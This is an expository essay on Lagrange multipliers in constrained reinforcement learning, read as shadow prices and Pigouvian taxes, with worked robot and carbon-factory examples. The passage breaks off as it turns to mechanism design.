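# Lagrange multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning as prices on unsafe behaviour

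## Constrained decision problems and their multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a program, by trial and error, to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a measured cost under a limit. The cost might count a delivery robot's collisions or a chatbot's harmful replies. The usual method multiplies the cost by a number, subtracts the product from the reward, and adjusts the number during training until the program keeps to the limit. That number is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and researchers often call it a price. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes it as the "price" of violating the constraint.

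It is unclear what kind of price a Lagrange multiplier would be, since nobody pays it to anybody. It might resemble a Pigouvian tax, which charges for each unit of a harmful activity an amount equal to the harm that unit does to others. It might instead resemble a payment in an auction, or just be a parameter that engineers adjust until a limit holds. All of these readings start from the same mathematics, which is fairly simple and predates modern reinforcement learning.

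### Reward, cost and budget

The learning program, called the agent, observes a state at each step (for a delivery robot, perhaps its position and battery level), takes an action, and receives a reward r, a number the designer has defined. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J_r. When a task has no natural end, designers usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, to keep the total finite. This setup is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

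A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second signal, the cost c, and a budget d. The problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_c is the expected total cost under the policy. If the cost is 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, J_c is the expected number of unsafe visits, discounted the same way as the reward. A problem can have many costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough to show how a multiplier acts as a price.

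The budget in a CMDP limits an expectation. A robot that causes one collision in every hundred deliveries has an expected cost of 0.01 per delivery, so a budget of 0.01 permits that collision. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. For example, a robot arm must never exceed the torque that would break it, and a car must never come closer than a minimum distance to another. Engineers often enforce such limits with a separate filter that blocks the offending action. With a CMDP budget, the designer decides how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate on average, and the agent may behave unsafely within that limit wherever doing so yields the most reward.

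The best policy may also have to randomise. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, work with "mixing policies", in which the agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. The 1996 paper *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, that policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

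Most of this theory predates the interest in safety. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the book with introducing the framework, though the 1996 paper had already proved results about it. Altman's main tool is the occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so with finitely many states and actions the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly.

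The idea of a price also depends on a geometric consequence of the linear form. If we plot each policy with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical, the points fill a convex region because policies can be mixed. The upper edge of this region, the reward-cost frontier, is therefore concave, so each additional unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the unit before it.

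### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between three routes. The slow route earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 0. The medium route earns 9 at a cost of 0.5, and the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 1. The cost could be the expected number of near misses with pedestrians per trip. There is one decision per trip and no discounting.

Suppose the budget is 0.25. Taking the slow route every time is allowed but uses none of the budget, while taking the medium route every time exceeds it. The optimal policy is to choose between slow and medium with equal probability, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.25 and an expected reward of 7.5. Mixing slow and fast in proportions of three to one would also use the whole budget, but the expected reward would be only 7.

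This problem is small enough to solve without a multiplier. Multipliers are useful for large problems because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no way to impose a separate limit on cost. The multiplier combines the cost and the reward into one number that these algorithms can maximise.

### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

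L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Expanding the bracket gives the expected total of r − λc, plus λd. Since λd does not depend on the policy, maximising the Lagrangian for any fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm will do. The reformulated problem replaces the limit on cost with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.

The multiplier λ penalises every unit of unsafe behaviour, including the units that the budget permits. "The price of violating the constraint" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the robot is penalised from its first near miss, well before it violates the constraint. The term λd offsets the penalty on the permitted amount, but it is the same for every route the robot could choose, so it doesn't affect behaviour.

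The scores of the three routes at different values of λ are easy to work out:

| Route | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium (9, 0.5) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Fast (10, 1) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The fast route is best when the price is below 2, the medium route when it is between 2 and 6, and the slow route when it is above 6. Designers very often choose a price by hand and keep it constant, which is called using a fixed penalty. The Lagrangian approach instead solves for the right price.

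### The dual problem and complementary slackness

The dual function g(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves at a given λ. For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as large as the best reward obtainable within the budget. The best policy that respects the budget has a cost of at most d, so the term −λ(J_c − d) is zero or positive, and the policy's Lagrangian is at least its reward. Since g(λ) is the maximum over all policies, it is at least that large too.

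Each λ therefore gives an upper bound, g(λ), on the reward the agent can earn while staying within its budget. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound, and λ* is the multiplier that achieves it. For the robot with a budget of 0.25, g(λ) is the highest score in the relevant column of the table plus 0.25λ, which gives 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at λ = 2, 7.5 at λ = 6 and 8 at λ = 8. The lowest bound is 7.5, at λ* = 6, which equals the reward of the coin-tossing robot. When the lowest bound equals the best reward achievable within the budget, as it does here, the problem has zero duality gap. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) establishes this property for a broad class of CMDPs.

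At a price of 6, the slow and medium routes both score 6, so the robot is indifferent between them. They must tie, because if one scored higher, a mixture of the two could not be a best response to the price. But the tie also means that the price does not determine the mixture. Always taking the slow route maximises the Lagrangian at λ* = 6, and so does always taking the medium route, which breaks the limit. Chen and colleagues stress that, for CMDPs in general, not every policy that is optimal at λ* solves the original problem.

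A solution must pass a further test, complementary slackness:

λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0

Either the optimal policy π* uses its budget exactly, or the multiplier λ* is zero. With no duality gap, J_r(π*) = g(λ*) ≥ J_r(π*) − λ*(J_c(π*) − d) ≥ J_r(π*), where the last step holds because π* keeps to the budget. Since both ends are equal, λ*(J_c(π*) − d) must be zero. For the robot, "always slow" fails this test because it leaves 0.25 of the budget unused while the multiplier is positive, and "always medium" fails because it exceeds the budget by 0.25. The even mixture of the two passes because it uses the budget exactly.

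If the budget rises to 1.5, the fast route's cost of 1 leaves half a unit unused, so λ* is 0. Any limit that does not bind has a price of zero, however dangerous the activity it limits.

### The shadow price

Let V(d) be the best reward available at budget d. For the robot, V is 6 at a budget of zero and rises by 6 per unit of budget as medium trips replace slow ones. At a budget of 0.5, every trip is medium and V is 9. V then rises by only 2 per unit as fast trips replace medium ones, until it reaches 10 at a budget of 1 and stays there.

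The multiplier at a budget of 0.25 was 6, which is the slope of V there. At a budget of 0.75, the optimum is an even mixture of medium and fast, which earns 9.5. Those two routes tie at 8 when λ = 2, so λ* is 2, which is again the slope of V. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) derives this equality in general from the envelope theorem. When the budget rises slightly, the Lagrangian changes because the term λd grows and because the optimal policy and multiplier shift a little. At an optimum, the shift has no first-order effect on the value, so only the growth in λd remains, which is λ* per unit of d.

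This is why economists call λ* a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the term with a firm that makes several goods from limited inputs. The multiplier on an input is the most the firm would pay per unit for a little more of it, even if there is no market for that input. In a CMDP, the limited input is the cost budget, and λ* is the extra reward per unit from a slightly larger budget.

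At a budget of exactly 0.5, however, the robot always takes the medium route and earns 9. The dual function also equals 9 for every λ from 2 to 6, so any multiplier in that range is optimal. The frontier has a kink at this point because a small increase in budget raises the reward by 2 per unit, while a small decrease lowers it by 6 per unit. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) concludes that, for such cases in general, a multiplier is only an upper bound on the shadow price, so the smallest multiplier is the one to use. For the robot the smallest is 2, which matches the gain from extra budget. Someone who found λ = 5 in the training log might infer that another 0.1 of budget would add 0.5 to the reward, but it would add only 0.2.

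Kinks are normal in these problems. With finitely many states and actions, the frontier consists of straight segments that meet at corners, and each corner is a deterministic policy. A designer who sets the budget to the measured cost of a sensible existing policy may well land on a corner.

The multiplier λ* is finite if some policy stays strictly under the limit, a requirement called Slater's condition. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, explains this geometrically. λ* is the slope of a straight line that touches the frontier at the budget, and Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical. Chen and colleagues use any policy strictly under the limit to calculate an upper bound on λ*. They subtract the policy's reward from an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the budget, then divide by the policy's unused budget. For example, at a budget of 0.25, the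 slow route leaves 0.25 unused and earns 6, and no route earns more than 10, so λ* is at most 4/0.25 = 16. Replacing 10 with the exact optimum of 7.5 lowers the bound to 6, which is the true value of λ*.

When the budget is zero, no route comes in strictly under the limit, so the bound fails and every λ of 6 or more is optimal. Zero tolerance therefore determines only a minimum price.

The multiplier is measured in reward per unit of cost. If the robot's designer counted near misses per hundred trips instead of per trip, λ* would fall from 6 to 0.06, but the robot would behave as before. Comparing two systems' multipliers therefore doesn't show, on its own, which system is more dangerous.

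The shadow price has a natural meaning in a larger example from Rawat. A factory chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty energy, which emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide per unit of output, or clean energy, which emits 0.5 tons but costs more. With no limit on emissions, the best policy earns a discounted profit of 273. Rawat sets a carbon budget of 31.35 tons, 30 per cent of what that policy emits, and solves the linear programme exactly. Profit falls to 186.4 and the shadow price is 1.20, so raising the budget by one ton would add about 1.20 to profit. The exact solution randomises between dirty and clean energy in only one state, as expected in theory with one constraint.

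A problem with several limits has a multiplier for each one. *CLAUSE* (2025), an agent system that answers questions by searching a graph of facts, separately limits the number of graph links it uses, the number of steps it takes and the amount of text it processes. The multiplier on text is the gain in accuracy from allowing one more unit of text, and the other two multipliers have the same interpretation. None of these three quantities is a harm, and the same formula applies to processing time, carbon and collisions. The shadow price measures the reward the agent forgoes because of the limit, and its derivation does not involve injury to anyone.

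### Dual ascent

In the robot example λ* can be read straight off the frontier. In a real training run nobody knows the frontier, so the algorithm has to find the price by feedback. Dual ascent does this with a short loop:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the agent on the reward r − λc.
3. Measure the agent's cost.
4. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), where η is a small positive step size.
5. Return to step 2.

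The price λ rises when the agent's cost exceeds the limit d and falls when the cost is below it, but it never drops below zero, since a negative price would reward the agent for incurring cost. This rule follows from the dual problem, which minimises g. The slope of g at λ is d minus the cost of the optimal policy for that λ, so moving λ in the direction of cost − d decreases g. The name "ascent" is confusing here because it comes from the convention, which Chen and colleagues follow, of minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. Under that convention the dual problem is a maximisation, so the same update increases the dual function.

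In step 2, some algorithms solve the whole reinforcement learning problem again each time λ changes, which takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues show that improving the policy once per change of λ is enough, provided that the final output is a mixture of all the policies along the way. Methods that update the policy and the multiplier together this way are called primal-dual methods. Borkar (2005) presented an early one for reinforcement learning in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates how good the current behaviour is, and the actor adjusts the policy accordingly. Borkar's analysis combines the envelope theorem with a theory of processes that learn at different speeds. His version kept its estimates in a lookup table, which later authors replaced with function approximation so that the method could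 handle larger problems.

According to Rawat, the dominant method today is PPO-Lagrangian. It runs proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update, with two critics, one for reward and one for cost. It scores each action by its estimated reward advantage minus λ times its estimated cost advantage. After each policy update, it adjusts λ by the rule in step 4.

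Suppose the loop runs on the robot with a budget of 0.25 and a step size of 1, and the robot always picks the route with the highest score. In the first three rounds it takes the fast route and exceeds the budget by 0.75 each time, which raises λ to 2.25. The medium route now scores highest. It exceeds the budget by only 0.25 a round, so λ takes another fifteen rounds to reach 6. From then on the robot alternates between the medium and slow routes, and λ stays within 0.25 of 6. The average over many rounds approaches the optimal mixture, though no single round contains it. Multipliers in real training can oscillate far more widely than this.

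In Rawat's factory example, a simple learning algorithm with dual ascent was run ten times. λ rose from zero and settled at about 1.40, roughly 17 per cent above the exact shadow price of 1.20, so it overestimated what another ton of permitted emissions would be worth. It still kept average emissions to 28.44 tons, under the budget of 31.35, and profit was 178.4 against a possible 186.4. The learned policy did not randomise, so it could only approximate the exact solution, which may account for some of the difference.

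### A bound on total overspending

Dual ascent comes with a guarantee that needs no theory of the agent at all. Let c_t be the measured cost in round t, and start from λ = 0. Because max(0, z) is never less than z, each round gives λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_t + η(c_t − d). Add these inequalities over T rounds, and the intermediate multipliers cancel:

(c_0 − d) + (c_1 − d) + … + (c_{T−1} − d) ≤ λ_T/η

The total excess cost after T rounds is at most the current multiplier divided by the step size. This bound holds regardless of how well the agent performs, whether training has converged, or whether the environment has changed during those rounds. It also holds for any stretch of rounds ending at round T, because starting the sum later only subtracts an earlier multiplier from the current one, and multipliers cannot be negative.

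The argument comes from queueing theory, and *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (2014) uses it with a backlog in place of a multiplier. Cost arrives like work at a server, the server clears d units per round, and whatever it doesn't clear waits in line. The length of the line is λ/η. In the robot example, the bound holds with equality. After eighteen rounds, λ is 6 and the total excess cost is also 6, from three rounds at 0.75 and fifteen at 0.25. Because λ then stays near 6, so does the total, and after 600 rounds the average excess is about 0.01 per trip.

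Some algorithms aim slightly inside the limit. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) adds a small safety margin to each update of the queue. Over a long enough run, the accumulated margin offsets the violation that the queue would otherwise allow, which reduces the bound on total violation to zero.

The smaller λ_T is, the more useful the guarantee. Suppose the robot ignores the price and takes the fast route every time. With a step size of 1, λ rises by 0.75 each round, so after T rounds the bound on the overspend is 0.75T, which is exactly what the robot has overspent. For the average excess to shrink towards zero, λ has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and that happens only if the agent eventually responds to the price. Capping λ causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues keep the multiplier inside a fixed range, which their convergence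 proof requires, but the inequality above does not apply in any round where the cap holds λ down. Overspending can then continue without raising λ.

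## The view that multipliers are Pigouvian taxes on unsafe behaviour

Dual ascent raises λ, the penalty on unsafe behaviour, until the agent causes less of it, much as a Pigouvian tax makes a polluter cut emissions. If λ is such a tax, it has a meaning outside the training run, because it measures the harm a unit of unsafe behaviour does to other people.

### Pigou's argument

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou distinguishes an investment's private net product, which is what the investor receives, from its social net product, which also includes the benefits and harms to everyone else. Investors consider just the private product, so self-interest directs resources to their most valuable uses only where the two products are equal at the margin.

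Factory smoke is one of Pigou's examples of a gap between private and social net product. Smoke in large towns damages buildings and vegetables, and makes households pay for extra washing, cleaning and artificial light. Factory owners get back little of what they spend on preventing smoke, so they spend too little on it. Pigou also mentions the landowner whose game preserve fills a neighbour's fields with rabbits, the motorist who wears out the road, and the drinks trade, which makes extra police and prisons necessary.

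Contracts can close some gaps. A tenant farmer has little reason to improve the soil near the end of a lease unless the landlord promises compensation. A contract cannot fix the smoke, because the households that suffer from it are not parties to any contract between the factory and its customers. The State can still close the gap, and Pigou describes taxes and bounties as the most obvious means. His examples include special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for roads.

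Historians disagree about how far Pigou recommended such taxes. Aslanbeigui and Oakes, in *On Pigou's Theory of Economic Policy Analysis*, argue that it is a mistake to think he advocated taxes on externalities at all. They say he analysed policies that others had proposed and attached conditions to every judgement. The wording of his chapter partly supports them, since he says only that the State can remove the gap "if it so chooses", and he gives no rate in his passage on taxes. But he also writes that the principle of making people contribute to the costs they impose is "susceptible of general application", which sounds like more than neutral analysis.

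The rule for setting the tax rate comes from economists who followed Pigou. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, set the rate equal to the marginal net damage, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. They add that this damage should be measured at the best level of the activity, where it may differ from the damage today. Suppose each unit of a factory's output now causes 50 cents of smoke damage, but would cause 20 cents once the factory had installed the right equipment. The correct tax is 20 cents, because a tax of 50 cents would make the factory cut its smoke further than is worth the cost.

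### The agent as a taxed firm

Suppose a firm earns a pre-tax profit P(e) when it emits e units of smoke, and pays a tax of t per unit. It chooses e to maximise P(e) − te, so it keeps emitting until one more unit would add only t to its pre-tax profit. An agent trained on r − λc maximises J_r − λJ_c. This is the same problem, with reward in place of profit, cost in place of emissions and λ in place of t. A delivery robot trained at λ = 4 will accept another near miss only if it gains at least 4 in extra reward.

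The analogy covers incentives as well as algebra. A robot rewarded for deliveries ignores the pedestrians it frightens, just as a factory ignores the laundry bills its smoke causes its neighbours, because the harm is not part of the quantity it maximises. Like Pigou's State, the designer can include the harm in that quantity as a charge. The charge is not paid in money, but the argument only requires it to change behaviour. The constant λd in the Lagrangian also fits the analogy, since it works like a free allowance of d units.

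With a tax, the regulator also doesn't need to know which factories can cut emissions most cheaply. Baumol and Oates imagine a city that wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions. Ordering every factory to halve its own is wasteful if one can cut them at a tenth of another's cost. Under a uniform tax, each factory cuts until the next cut would cost as much as the tax. The cost of a further cut is then the same at every factory, so shifting cuts between factories can't lower the total cost. Baumol and Oates cite one estimate that uniform taxes would have met a water quality target at about half the cost of direct controls.

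For a single agent, the different situations it meets correspond to the factories. Suppose the robot causes ten near misses a week in the old town and ten in the suburbs, and that avoiding one reduces its reward by 1 unit in the old town and 10 in the suburbs. Halving the near misses in both districts would reduce its reward by 55. With a charge of 4 per near miss, the robot avoids all ten in the old town and none in the suburbs, which removes the same number of near misses but reduces its reward by only 10. An advantage of a price over a list of rules is that nobody has to tell the robot where to slow down, provided that a near miss is equally bad in both places.

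Researchers in the field use the word "price". Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation", much as Kushwaha and colleagues do. *CLAUSE* lists its three multipliers as "resource prices", and one of the system's agents follows the taxed firm's rule almost literally, editing the graph only when an edit's estimated value exceeds its cost times the multiplier. Operators can set either hard budgets or fixed prices for each question without retraining the system.

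Graph edits and extra text burden whoever runs the system, and Rawat's "shadow price" is the value of a looser limit, so none of these descriptions equates the multiplier with harm to anybody. The Pigouvian reading adds the claim that λ is the right size for a tax, and so equals the marginal harm. That claim needs its own argument and holds only under a particular condition.

### When the multiplier equals the harm

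The shadow price λ* is also the marginal abatement cost, the reward that the agent gives up to reduce its cost by one more unit. A Pigouvian tax equals the marginal harm h, the harm that one more unit of cost does to other people. The marginal abatement cost depends on how much reward the agent could otherwise get, while the marginal harm depends on how the agent's behaviour affects the pedestrians.

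The multiplier equals the Pigouvian tax if the designer chose the budget well. With V(d) as before, let H(d) be the harm the agent does when it uses the whole budget. A designer who cares about both should choose d to maximise V(d) − H(d). If both curves are smooth, their slopes are equal at the best budget. The slope of V is λ* and the slope of H is h, so λ* = h there. At any other budget the agent still faces a well-defined price, but that price is not the Pigouvian tax.

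Suppose that each near miss in the three-route example does harm worth 4 units of reward. At a tax of 4 the medium route scores highest, so the robot takes it. A designer who sets a budget instead gets the following results:

| Budget | λ* | Reward | Harm | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 or more | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 6 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 9.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
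| 1 | 0 to 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

With a budget of 0.25 the price is 6, which is too high because another unit of near misses would earn 6 in reward and do only 4 in harm. The limit is stricter than the harm justifies. With a budget of 0.75 the price is 2, and the last near misses the robot causes do twice as much harm as they earn in reward. Near misses are equally harmful in both cases, so the difference in price comes from the limit.

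The multiplier can rise while the harm per unit of unsafe behaviour falls. In Baumol and Oates's smoke example, the damage per unit falls from 50 cents to 20 as the factory cleans up, whereas tightening a budget raises λ* or leaves it unchanged. A designer who tightened the budget and read the rising multiplier as a measure of harm would wrongly conclude that each remaining unit was doing more damage.

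Even with the right budget, the multiplier in the training log may not equal the right tax. At a budget of 0.5, dual ascent that starts from zero with small steps raises λ until it just passes 2. The robot then switches from the fast route to the medium one, which brings its cost to exactly the budget, so λ stops changing. The robot behaves exactly as it would under a tax of 4, but λ stays near 2.

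### The carbon-constrained factory

The carbon example from Rawat looks like the best place to find a Pigouvian tax in reinforcement learning, since carbon emissions are the textbook case for one. Each day the factory has between 0 and 8 units in stock and faces either low or high demand. It makes up to 3 units, all with the same kind of energy. A unit sells for 10. It costs 2 to make with dirty energy and 5 with clean, and each unsold unit costs 1 to store. The discount factor is 0.95. With 18 states and 8 actions, the linear programme has only 144 variables, so Rawat can compare the learned results with exact ones:

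| Policy | Discounted profit | Discounted emissions (tons) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon limit, exact | 273.0 | 104.5 | none |
| No carbon limit, learned | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Budget of 31.35, exact | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Budget of 31.35, learned | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

With the limit in place, the standard errors of the learned averages are 4.0 for profit and 3.60 for emissions. The multiplier hardly varied between runs and peaked at 1.405, so it settled without much overshoot. Rawat evaluated the learned policies over only 100 days. He estimates that this lowers their measured profit by one or two per cent and explains part of the gap from the exact values.

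The price of 1.20 is the cost of avoiding one ton of emissions. Switching one unit of production from dirty to clean energy costs an extra 3 and cuts its emissions from 3 tons to 0.5, and 3 divided by 2.5 is 1.20. This price depends only on the two energy sources. If a unit of clean energy cost 4 to make instead of 5, the price would fall to 0.80 per ton, even though a ton of carbon dioxide would do as much damage as before.

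Rawat's model has no damage function to represent the harm from a warmer climate, and its carbon budget comes from the factory's own emissions. Setting a Pigouvian tax requires the harm per ton, and the best choice of energy and the right budget depend heavily on that number. If a ton did 0.50 of harm, a unit would cost 3.50 with dirty energy and 5.25 with clean, including the harm, so the factory should stay with dirty energy and the budget would be far too strict. If a ton did 2 of harm, the totals would be 8 and 6, so the factory should use only clean energy and the budget would be too loose. The budget of 31.35 tons is right only if the harm is about 1.20 per ton.

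The learned price of 1.40 is even further from a measure of harm, because its excess over 1.20 reflects how the algorithm learned. At 1.40, a unit made with dirty energy costs 6.20 including the charge, compared with 5.70 for one made with clean energy. A factory that responded exactly to these costs would therefore stop using dirty energy. Even at full production, it would emit at most 30 discounted tons, which is under the budget.

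### Raising a tax until a standard holds

Economists met the same difficulty with real pollution. Baumol and Oates think regulators can rarely set a Pigouvian tax, because they would need to put a money value on damage to health, ugliness and much else. They would also need to value the damage that would remain in a cleaner world, which nobody has yet observed. Taxing current damage and then revising the tax as the damage falls may not converge on the right answer, even in theory.

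They propose an alternative that closely resembles dual ascent. The community picks a standard, such as a maximum concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air, and taxes emissions. If the air is still too dirty, it raises the tax. They admit that the standard is "somewhat arbitrary" and that the result will not in general be efficient, but a uniform tax still achieves the chosen reduction at the least cost. They would use such standards sparingly, mainly where the present harm is clearly large and a feasible cut in emissions would clearly reduce it a lot.

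This describes a learned multiplier better than Pigou's own tax does. The budget corresponds to the standard, and λ is whatever charge is needed to meet it. A constrained agent that reaches λ* gives up as little reward as possible to meet its limit, which is valuable even when the limit has no deeper justification.

Baumol and Oates also explain, in a footnote, how a tax set to meet a standard can become a Pigouvian tax. If the community tightens its standard whenever the benefit of a further cut exceeds the cost, and judges those benefits accurately, it reaches the Pigouvian result, at least when there is only one best outcome. A designer could do the same with a CMDP by adding an outer loop that trains to the budget, compares λ* with an estimate of the harm, h, and then loosens the budget if λ* is higher or tightens it if λ* is lower. Starting from a budget of 0.25, the robot's designer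 would find a λ* of 6 and a harm of 4, and would loosen the budget until it reached 0.5. The loop turns the multiplier into a Pigouvian tax, but only because the designer supplies h, which the ordinary method does not require.

### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

A designer who knew both the harm and the whole reward-cost frontier could set either the tax or the budget and get the same behaviour, except at ties and kinks. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), makes this point about planners in general, then examines what changes when they are unsure. A fixed price holds the marginal cost of abatement steady and lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity lets the marginal cost vary. In reinforcement learning, a fixed penalty is a price instrument and a CMDP is a quantity instrument, even though the algorithm uses a price to enforce the CMDP's budget.

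Weitzman's result follows from a short calculation, which Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets up with straight-line approximations. Let q be the amount of abatement, such as the number of near misses the robot avoids, and let q̂ be the amount that looks best in advance. Near q̂:

- the marginal benefit of abatement is B′ + B″(q − q̂), where B″ is negative because further cuts matter less;
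- the marginal cost is C′ + α + C″(q − q̂), where C″ is positive and α is a surprise with mean zero and variance σ².

The planner sets B′ = C′. Under a quota, the producer delivers q̂ whatever the surprise. Under a price of B′, the producer abates until its marginal cost equals the price, so it departs from q̂ by −α/C″. When abatement turns out to be expensive, it abates less. That saves money but also gives up some benefit. Adding up the two effects and averaging over surprises gives the expected advantage of the price:

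Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

If the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, Δ is positive and the price does better; if it is steeper, the quota does better. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) finds that the same criterion holds when several governments regulate pollution that crosses their borders and each acts strategically, provided their uncertainties are independent.

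Suppose the robot's designer settled on the medium route in advance, using either a tax of 4 or a budget of 0.5. Roadworks then end, and the fast route earns 11.5 instead of 10. If every near miss still does 4 of harm, the robot should switch, because the fast route is now worth 7.5 after subtracting the harm, against 7 for the medium route. The robot can switch under the tax but not under the budget. The strongest practical argument for the Pigouvian approach is that when marginal harm is constant and known, a tax at that rate gives the right incentive whatever the frontier turns out to be.

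Now suppose that near misses do 4 of harm each up to an average of 0.5 per trip, but 20 each beyond that, because pedestrians start avoiding the street altogether. Under the tax of 4, the robot still takes the fast route, where the harm is 12 and the net result is −0.5. Under the budget, it stays on the medium route, which is still worth 7. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Paying airlines per flight would be efficient in a narrow sense, but the number of planes would be uncertain, and too few would mean disaster.

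Many of the harms that worry safety researchers are plausibly more like the rescue than the steady accumulation of near misses, and this favours budgets. A chatbot's mildly unhelpful replies may each do about the same small amount of harm, but a leak of dangerous instructions may do most of its damage the first time. In that case, the slope argument supports a very low budget or outright prohibition.

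The formula omits uncertainty about the harm because Weitzman assumes that surprises in benefits are independent of surprises in costs, so this uncertainty makes a price and a budget worse by the same amount. The assumption fails if the most lucrative routes also turn out to be the most dangerous. A fixed price then makes the robot abate least where abatement matters most, which favours a budget.

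Weitzman's comparison concerns instruments that stay in place for a while. He notes that it no longer matters if planners can adjust continually and producers respond at once. Training in a simulator is fairly close to that case, since the designer can change λ after every round without putting real pedestrians at risk. The comparison therefore applies to whatever the designer leaves fixed, which is the weight in a fixed-penalty system and the budget in a CMDP.

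He also doubts that setting prices takes less information, since in principle the planner needs the same knowledge to set the right price as to set the right quantity. He points out that private firms could allocate internal resources by charging their divisions for them, but almost never do. Ford and General Motors tried limited versions and went back to ordinary planning. A designer training an agent is in some ways closer to a firm directing a division than to a state taxing parties it doesn't control, so economists' general preference for taxes is weak evidence about what the designer should do.

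### Side-effect penalties as posted taxes

In a fixed-penalty system, the designer sets the penalty rate before training and accepts however much of the behaviour results. The usual complaint is that this gives up control over the total. A fixed penalty is closer in form to a Pigouvian tax than a learned multiplier is, but whether it is Pigouvian in substance depends on how the designer chose the rate.

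Penalties for side effects are a good test, because researchers designed them to protect things that the task reward leaves out. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one called attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The agent has a set of auxiliary goals alongside its real task. For each auxiliary goal i, it learns Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. The training reward is then:

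R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Here ∅ means doing nothing. The fraction measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve, relative to what it could achieve if it did nothing. Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it waits. Driving through a garden gate saves time but reduces one of them to 4. The change is 6 out of 20, or 0.3, so at λ = 5 the charge is 1.5. The robot will break the gate only if that raises its expected return on the task by more than 1.5.

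The weight λ is an exchange rate between task reward and this measure of change. Turner and his co-authors interpret it loosely as how far the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. On that reading, λ reflects the designer's confidence rather than an estimate of what a broken gate costs its owner. The absolute value is also hard to reconcile with Pigou, who would tax harms and pay bounties for benefits, because it penalises the agent for increasing its ability to achieve an auxiliary goal as well as for reducing it. A Pigouvian version would require knowing which changes hurt somebody, and much of the appeal of a general side-effect penalty is that it avoids that question.

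Engineers often choose their weights by trial and error. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares several hand-set weights with a learned multiplier for an agent that must follow electricity demand while keeping temperatures within limits. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5, which happened to be close to the learned values, did much better, but the learned multiplier led to the fewest and smallest violations. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a better tax than 0.1 for keeping temperatures within their limits, but neither weight is an estimate of the harm overheating causes people.

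A posted tax is properly Pigouvian when the designer has measured the harm and charges for it at that rate. Some work on multiple learning agents comes close to this, because each agent's effect on the others appears in their rewards. *LOPT* (2023), for example, trains a central planner to set taxes and allowances that maximise the agents' total welfare. With one agent and a designer-written cost signal, the people who bear the harm have no rewards in the system, so someone has to supply h from outside it.

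## The view that learned prices act like payments in mechanism design

Setting a Pigouvian charge requires an estimate of the harm, and the people who know the harm best are usually those who suffer it. They have a reason to exaggerate it, just as the robot's owner has a reason to overstate the value of a fast delivery. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make good decisions using reports from people who may lie. Its main tool is a payment that makes lying unprofitable. If λ were such a payment, people would have a reason to report honestly, and the designer would not have to find h alone.

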